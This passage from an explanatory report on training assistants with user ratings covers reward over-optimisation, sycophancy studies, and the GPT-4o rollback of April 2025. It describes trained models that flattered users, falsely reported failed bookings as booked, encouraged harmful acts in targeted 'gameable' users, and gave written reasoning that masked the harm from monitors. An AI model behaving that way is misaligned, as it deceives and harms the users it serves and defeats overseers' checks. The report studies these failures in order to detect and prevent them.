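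Which replies the developer labels can matter more than how many. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia questions in which the user had stated a wrong answer. A model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, but an AI judge rewarded agreement. Optimising for the judge's scores raised the error rate to 37.7%.

The researchers then corrected the judge with 256 true labels. When they labelled the model's ordinary answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and the judge's mistakes were on the wrong ones. Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, starts from the answers that a model optimised for the judge would give, and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. With this method, half the labels fell on wrong answers, and the error rate dropped to 2.1%. The model could choose between only two answers,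 so they calculated these results exactly without training it.

They also trained a model to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave complete records higher scores, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. After a correction based on eight labelled notes from the ordinary model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With eight notes chosen by envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Another AI model provided the true labels in place of physicians.

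A developer could use the same idea with a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings. The developer would train a trial version of the assistant hard on the ratings, without releasing it, and have annotators check its replies. The annotators have to be able to tell whether an answer is right, because users who enjoy agreement would repeat the judge's mistake.

Collecting new labels after each round of training also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased, most when they trained each reward model on data from all rounds so far. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original model was safer than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover from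 early over-optimisation.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally gives a reply with a very high score. Suppose it gives replies that score above a threshold t with probability 10/t. These replies alone add at least 10 to the average score, however high t is. Their contribution to the KL divergence from the starting model is roughly their new probability times the logarithm of how many times more likely they have become.

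To compare the costs, suppose the starting model's probability of a score above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case:

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 reply in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 reply in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 reply in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so the policy can get a high average score with almost no penalty. If the enormous scores are errors, users get no more help than before. With a light tail, extreme scores are so improbable at the start that making them more common still incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Independence is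 a strong assumption, which flattery violates if it tends to replace good advice.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores, but the strings they found were so improbable that using the best one in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

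Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails artificially by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. This preserved the order of the replies but greatly exaggerated the extremes. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. With an ordinary KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. They remained much more stable with a penalty based on *Rényi divergence*, which charges more for replies that have become many times more common. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 version,

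D₂ = ln Σ π(y|x)² / π₀(y|x)

stays at about 4.6 in all three rows of the table, while the KL cost falls almost to zero.

A simpler protection is to keep the reward within a fixed range. A predicted probability of a thumbs-up always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. The developer can still create extreme values by multiplying this reward by a large inverse propensity weight, such as the 250 in the warm and blunt example. A bounded reward also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. The home-repair assistant learned to flatter even though its reward for a reply could never exceed 1.

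### Comparing the controls

Each of the usual controls helps with some of the four failures.

| Control | Failures it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight on the rating | All four, by reducing the pressure | Harmful behaviour that no other reward discourages |
| KL penalty | Mainly extremal | Flaws already common in the starting model's replies |
| Early stopping | Any failure that lowers an independent measure | Damage that the measure doesn't detect |
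| Ensemble of reward models | Regressional, and extremal where the models disagree | Errors that the models share |
| Minimum helpfulness score | Causal and extremal, if the score falls | Errors in the helpfulness score |

None of them replaces the limits on each account's ratings that protect against malicious users.

#### A low weight

The effect of a weight depends on the KL penalty. If training reaches the best policy for a total reward R and a penalty of strength β, that policy is

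π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(R/β)

Suppose 5% of the starting model's replies flatter the user, and flattery raises the rating by 1 point but doesn't affect the other rewards. If w is the weight on the rating and β is the size of the penalty, the share of flattering replies after training depends only on w/β. It rises to 12.5% when w/β is 1, 51% when it is 3 and 89% when it is 5. Halving w reduces flattery as much as doubling β, but doubling β also weakens the other rewards.

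Han and colleagues found that comparing several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimisation at Meta. Farewells still became nearly three times as common at the lower of the two weights they tried. A low weight works best when another reward penalises the unwanted behaviour.

#### A KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a tighter KL limit still leaves the developer optimising the wrong reward, but over a smaller range. It also points out that some large training runs for reasoning have succeeded without a KL penalty. At least one used rule-based rewards, which are harder to fool than predicted thumbs-up ratings.

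For learned rewards, recent evidence still mostly favours a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, results were much better with the penalty than without it. When the researchers first trained the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar replies, the policy did better without the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on training reasoning models, recommends adding a KL penalty when training collapses early. Together with other adjustments, such as keeping rewards between −1 and 1, this extended stable training from 350 steps to 950.

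The choice of reference model, from which divergence is measured, also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty, a penalty that loosened over time, and a penalty whose reference model was periodically reset to a more recent version of the model being trained. Resetting the reference model did best, followed by the loosening penalty. But each reset allows the model to move further from the original. If a company trains each release from the previous one and measures divergence from that release, the KL divergence may be small each time, but the assistant may be very different after ten releases.

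#### Early stopping

*EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops training after a set number of consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. The number has to allow for noise, because even if quality is constant and the errors in the score are independent, any four scores in a row have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines. Waiting for more declines reduces false alarms but wastes training, and occasional upward errors may hide a slow decline.

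The evaluation score must also be independent of the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that wrote explanations of defects for an AI judge. Changing the system's instructions raised the pass rate of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because they now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, but a developer who relied on the judge to decide when to stop optimising would have continued.

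#### An ensemble of reward models

The developer can train several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for this. There are several ways to combine the scores, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ones are special cases or approximations of a single formula:

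r̃ = −β · ln( average of e^(−r/β) )

Here r is each model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score a flattering reply at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all score a plain one at 0.5. The flattering reply has the higher average, at 0.6. With β = 0.2, the formula gives it 0.31, which is lower than the plain reply's 0.5.

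This works only when at least one model gives the flawed reply a low score. If all three learned from ratings by users who enjoy praise, they might all give the flattering reply 0.9. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several real reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure with a group of AI evaluators on school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

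#### A minimum helpfulness score

Constrained training maximises one reward while keeping others above set minimums, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes. For example, an assistant could earn as many hearts as possible while keeping its average helpfulness above 1.5. The training program often raises the weight on helpfulness when the average is too low and lowers it when the average is well above the minimum.

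The minimum helpfulness score needs some justification. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) measured the helpfulness of the starting model and of a policy that always picked the most helpful reply available, then set the minimum 70% of the way from the first score to the second. If those scores were 1.0 and 2.0, the minimum would be 1.7. The experiment's scores come from learned reward models, so they don't show whether people would have found the replies more helpful.

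A minimum average helpfulness score also allows trade-offs between replies. An assistant could say goodbye too early in 3% of conversations and still meet the minimum by scoring slightly higher in the rest. Han and colleagues' untested suggestion to reward hearts only when helpfulness is high could avoid this if the developer applied it to each reply. With either method, the helpfulness score is another proxy, and training will favour replies that score higher than they should.

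### Choosing the weight

Because no control catches everything, developers have to test the trained models. A practical procedure is:

1. Choose measures that no part of the training uses, and decide how large a fall in each is acceptable.
2. Train versions at several weights, including zero, with the same data, KL penalty and number of steps.
3. Score every version on those measures, using the same prompts.
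4. Find the lowest weight at which any measure falls by more than the acceptable amount, and choose a weight below it.
5. Check the chosen version on new prompts before testing it with users.

The measures should cover different kinds of damage. They might include annotators' blind comparisons, factual questions with known answers, and the product's own record of whether a task succeeded. Helpfulness scores from a reward model used in training don't qualify. Here are invented results for a home-repair assistant:

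| Weight on the rating | Predicted thumbs-up rate | Annotators prefer it to the zero-weight version | Factual errors | Repairs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – | 8.0% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 52% | 7.9% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 53% | 8.1% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 51% | 9.4% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 6.9% | 46% | 12.8% | 63% |

The thumbs-up rate is highest at a weight of 0.4, where the assistant is clearly worse. At 0.2, annotators still slightly prefer the new version to the one with zero weight, but it makes more factual errors. If the team had decided that errors may rise by at most one percentage point, it would choose 0.1. Averaging the measures into one score could hide the added errors, because the annotators' preference could offset them.

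The tests need enough examples to detect the damage. With 2,000 factual questions per version, chance could easily produce the rise in errors from 8.1% to 9.4%, but with 5,000 it would be unlikely to. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annotators' preference from 50% to 47%, the team would need about 2,200 comparisons. If it can't run tests of that size, it should choose a lower weight, since stopping well short of the peak usually gives a better result than going well past it.

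Choosing the best of several versions is also a mild form of optimisation, and part of the winner's score will be due to luck. The new prompts in the last step correct for this. If a team reuses the same tests for many releases, it will come to favour models that do well on those questions, so it should replace some of them each time. It should also compare the weights again whenever the reward model, the starting model or the KL penalty changes, because the same weight can then have a different effect.

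## When the model learns to influence the people who rate it

A rating depends on both the reply and the user, and the reply can change what the user believes, notices or decides to do before they rate it. A model can therefore get better ratings by influencing users without helping them more. This can happen without anyone intending it. If replies that influence users get more thumbs-up, training makes those replies more common, as Meta's training did with farewells.

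Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book a flight to New York, and the booking system fails. An honest reply reports the error and may well get a thumbs-down. The assistant could instead please the user by praising the trip, hide the failure by saying that the flight is booked, or steer the user away from the trip by suggesting that New York is miserable in winter, so that they no longer mind about the booking.

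Anyone who reads the conversation can usually recognise excessive praise, but developers have to check the booking record to find a hidden failure. Steering can look like sensible advice in any one conversation, and developers may notice it only when fewer users than before end up with a flight.

### How people rate a reply that takes their side

Most research on pleasing users concerns *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants do this and how people respond.

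When asked for personal advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often, on average, than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases when tested on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply about it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The AI either endorsed the participant's behaviour or disapproved of it. These are the estimated effects of endorsement, in points on seven-point scales:

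| Participant's answer | Imagined conflict, reply's tone varied | Imagined conflict, reply's stated author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement made people less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated it as better advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A thumbs-up would have recorded only the participant's satisfaction. Some of the harm fell on the other person, who had no AI reply to rate.

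Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but labelling it as AI-written did not significantly change its effect on their views.

The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't show how many people later reconciled. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so their results show that ratings can reward sycophancy, but not how much training on them would increase it.

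Earlier evidence came from people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described pairs from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected which reply people chose. Other things being equal, people preferred the reply that agreed with the user.

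Two papers from November 2026 complicate this account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three sets of comparisons and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared preference data with the example replies that developers use at an earlier stage of training, and found that the preference data was not consistently more sycophantic. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is free of sycophancy before they train it on ratings, or that dropping the ratings would remove it.

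### Thumbs ratings on Claude

Anthropic has looked for a similar conflict between satisfaction and users' interests in its own assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

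Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Rates were much higher on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. False beliefs arose more often from Claude validating what the user already thought than from invented facts. In some conversations, it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution.

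The team then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across topics, so it wasn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously.

The ratings also differed according to whether users had noticed the harm. When a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, often including expressions of regret, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. For example, some had sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that it didn't sound like them. But when users had apparently adopted a false belief, the share was above average. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but training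 on those ratings may reward harm that users don't notice.

This evidence comes from real users, but it is only a correlation. Nobody showed the same users a less validating reply to see how they would have rated it, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People who seek validation may also rate more generously. Sharma and colleagues also note that a conversation that could have misled someone may not have done so.

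They also tested whether a reward model would reinforce the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the team selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, a broader goal than user satisfaction. Stronger selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. On these prompts, the broader training seems to have avoided the incentive in the raw ratings, but it didn't teach the reward model to select against disempowering replies.

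### Four experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such ratings from simulated users to see what it would learn. Neither Cheng's team nor Anthropic's did this. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, was small even then and is old now. It had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all the tests.

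In each round, the model held 160 conversations per scenario. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated the process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
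|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drinking, gambling, theft or violence |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | Not hearing about an error | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Having taken the step, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the risks and encourage the step |
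| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy and political settings rewarded pleasing the user, and the booking setting rewarded hiding a failure. The advice setting rewarded steering the user towards an action that would improve later ratings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being caught.

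The model learned to deceive without a separate step that taught it to. A few of its replies happened to come slightly closer to what the simulated users wanted, and each round of training built on those.

### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy setting, it is unrealistic to assume that everyone wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. A *gameable user* is someone the model can get a good rating from by giving harmful or deceptive replies. The other users gave good ratings to sound advice. The model could see a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were easily persuaded.

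Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose these are the chances of a thumbs-up:

| How the model replies | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 20% | 40% | 39.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |
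| Encourages only gameable users | 60% | 40% | 40.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower ratings, so the other users' feedback prevents it. But once the model can tell the groups apart, that feedback no longer protects the gameable users. With these numbers, encouragement gets higher ratings on average whenever there is at least a 47% chance, given the model's evidence, that the user is gameable.

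The training method also gave rare users more influence. When 2% of users are gameable, about three in every 160 conversations involve one. If those three conversations got the highest ratings, they would make up three of the ten liked examples. Real logs of thumbs ratings also contain a disproportionate share of strong reactions.

Profiles that described gullibility made targeting easy, so the team tried other clues in tests where half the users were gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described gullibility. Removing obviously sensitive details from a profile may therefore not be enough to prevent targeting.

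In another test, gameable and other users started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later responses. It confused the two groups more often, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. A model that can't reliably identify gameable users can therefore harm other users too.

Average scores can hide all of this. Suppose reviewers score replies out of 10, and after an update the average rises from 8.0 to 8.1 for 98% of users but falls from 8.0 to 3.0 for the other 2%. The overall average is still 8.0. The thumbs-up rate doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rises in the example above. Reading conversations at random is also inefficient. A reviewer who reads 100 would see about two from the gameable group, with a 13% chance of seeing none.

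### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to every round of training, using replies that people had judged better or worse for helpfulness and safety. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only a little. A likely reason is that most safety examples concern openly harmful requests from users in general. The model can learn to handle those well and still treat one kind of user differently in one kind of conversation.

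They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. Another version kept the harmful conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

The booking results show how filtering out one bad behaviour can lead a model to learn another. The judge caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them. It then learned to discourage users from booking. Suppose a false confirmation would earn a rating of 9, a discouraging reply 6 and an honest report of the error 2. Once false confirmations are removed, discouragement is the best-rated option. The user still has no ticket, but the conversation looks much less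 suspicious.

A filter can also fail when the judge recognises most of the harm. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini could usually tell harmful replies from harmless ones and removed a large share of the conversations. But some borderline replies passed, and training on the best-rated of these was enough to make the model consistently harmful.

Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models, and many scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. The added safety data improved the scores, although the model still harmed users in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the safety data had fixed the problem.

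This was because the tests used prompts without the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. The behaviour did carry over from the exact situations in training to related topics, and often to the other settings.

Asking the model to reason in writing before it replied didn't help much either. The reasoning almost never led it to reject the harmful advice and usually presented the advice as being in the user's interest, so a monitor that trusts such explanations could miss the problem. These observations come from reading examples, so they don't give a reliable rate.

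### How much simulated users can prove

Critics can fairly object that Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to be exploitable. The booking tool always failed, and the simulation gave users a good experience when they took risks. The conversations also ended within a turn or two, whereas most real users would eventually complain about a ticket that didn't exist. A model that learns to exploit these simulated users may not learn the same behaviour from real ones.

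Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, but argue that the experiments are meant to show that this behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. It can emerge even if only a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful replies, because the model can learn to single them out. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) with human evaluators, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Williams and colleagues decided against training on real users because it would be expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful.

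The reply is convincing on whether a model can learn to target users, but it leaves open how strong the incentive is in a real product. Later studies of real people give a partial answer. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary participants, not just an unusually vulnerable few, rated endorsing replies higher. But the difference in the live chats was only about half a point out of seven, probably a much weaker reward than the simulated users gave. The ratings on Claude are consistent with these results, but they don't show that harmful replies would be among the best-rated in a training set.

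A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user rates the reply, the model has that user's messages and any profile the assistant keeps, which contain a lot of information about them. The model can use this information to personalise its help, but also to target the user with tricks that are likely to work on them.

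### A follow-up with eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users in each setting were gameable. In the advice and political settings, the model had to recognise them from how they wrote.

In one example, someone hoping to become a fashion model sent a message that invited approval, asking whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The trained AI model praised the idea and told them to go for it. When a tired new parent asked about smoking in a more cautious message, the AI model suggested healthier ways to cope with stress.

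The researchers measured targeting as a gap:

harm gap = average harm score for gameable users − average harm score for other users

A separate language model gave each reply a harm score from 1 to 10. The team then compared each model's largest gap during training with its size and with its earlier score on a standard sycophancy test. The table gives rank correlations:

| Setting | Model size | Safety score on the sycophancy test |
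|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Risky advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models did less targeted harm in therapy conversations but more in the other two settings. The sycophancy test predicted well only for risky advice. Its other two correlations could easily be due to chance, because there were only 11 models. Most of the other safety tests predicted little.

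To find out why size had opposite effects, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. When they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, larger models became safer, as in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at picking up a subtle wish for approval.

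Safety training offered some protection. Two models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, even though chat models of their own size did little or no harm. The training method may also have helped the safer models, because it compared five replies to the same prompt and so could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produced it fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data. A company that picks the best-rated conversations from a log of millions is probably doing something closer to what Williams and colleagues did.

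Early checks would not have identified the models at risk. One model with 4 billion parameters had no harm gap until halfway through training. Its gap then rose sharply and ended above those of two smaller models.

These users were simulated too, and the language model that supplied their ratings often gave different ratings from a second model. The harm scores are more reliable, since they matched the researchers' judgments of 150 replies about as well as those judgments matched each other. The models are all small by current standards, so the results don't show whether the largest ones would be safer or more dangerous.

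### What a team should inspect

A team should compare results between groups of users before looking at the overall average. Useful groups include people who seem distressed, people who ask for approval, and people who treat the assistant as an authority. Anthropic's study found that disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of such signs. The harm gap is a suitable measure as long as the team also reports each group's score, because the gap is also zero when the model treats everyone equally badly.

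Each group needs its own sample. To get 300 conversations from a group that makes up 2% of traffic, a team that samples at random would have to read about 15,000. The team can read far fewer if it uses a classifier to find likely members and then samples within the group. The classifier's labels are sensitive and can be wrong. Anthropic had language models label conversations and summarise clusters of them, so that researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats. Over 95% of the model's severity labels were within one level of a human's.

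A model can use clues that nobody thought to check, so the team should also compare its replies to pairs of prompts that ask the same question but differ in one detail of the user's profile or writing style. A difference in tone may be harmless personalisation, but if only one reply mentions the risks of smoking, the team has found a problem.

Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the training distribution, meaning the kinds of conversation that supply the ratings. Public tests may not contain the clues that trigger the behaviour, and outsiders can't do this inspection because they don't have the training data. The most informative conversations are the ones a judge flagged as harmful but users rated highly. The team should also read some highly rated conversations that the judge passed, because any subtler steering the judge missed would be there.

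Detecting hidden failures and steering requires checking the conversations against what actually happened. A travel company can count how many people who asked for a flight ended up with one, and how many dropped the idea after the assistant raised doubts. If the thumbs-up rate rises while completed bookings fall, someone should read the conversations from that period. Comparing these counts with counts from before the model was trained on ratings helps distinguish steering from ordinary changes of mind.

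If the product has no such record, a team can run experiments with volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether it changes what people believe or do. Both measurements are useful because a model may use such tactics without success, or change people's decisions without using any tactic on the researchers' list.

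## Deciding whether to release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it ran fixed tests, had experts talk to the new model and tried it on a small group of users. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published later in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on why it happened.

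### The candidate that won the A/B test

OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model for an update. The April candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to OpenAI's existing rewards.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and compared them in an A/B test. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

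OpenAI describes four main kinds of check for an update like this:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
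| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models included avoiding it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI and the Times describe the testers' warning differently. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too generous with praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding.

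OpenAI then had to decide whether to release a model that had good metrics but made a few experts uneasy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. Users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quicker than replacing the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paid users would follow later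 that day, Fortune reported.

The system prompt may have contributed to the problem. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it before and after the change. In the earlier version, as Fortune (2025) quotes it, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But OpenAI then replaced the whole model and later wrote that system prompts have less influence than training.

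### Competing explanations

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier of the company's posts, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's longer post of May 2 gives a more complicated explanation, which it calls an early assessment. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have weakened the primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs reward probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

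Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, put it more mildly, saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*).

These explanations are compatible, because giving too much weight to liked exchanges is one way to weaken the other rewards, but they suggest different precautions. If the weight was the whole problem, OpenAI could have fixed it by comparing several weights. If the changes combined, testing each one separately could have missed the danger. Suppose 1% of the old model's replies are flattering, and each of three changes triples the odds of a flattering reply. Any one change raises the share to about 3%, which a team might accept. All three together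 raise it to 21%. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. It has not published such a comparison or the reward weights.

The problem also seems to have begun before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. If earlier versions already flattered users, the April changes strengthened an existing tendency.

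That would help explain why the rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, and described its replies as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the Times reported that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Why the A/B test couldn't reveal the harm

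An A/B test scored on approval can't detect harm that a model causes by seeking approval. In the notation used for Goodhart's law, where a measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, the test estimates

change in M = change in G + change in ξ

Random assignment makes the estimate of the total trustworthy, but doesn't separate the two parts. Here are two invented updates, with changes in the thumbs-up rate in percentage points:

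| Source of the change | Honest update | Flattering update |
|---|---|---|
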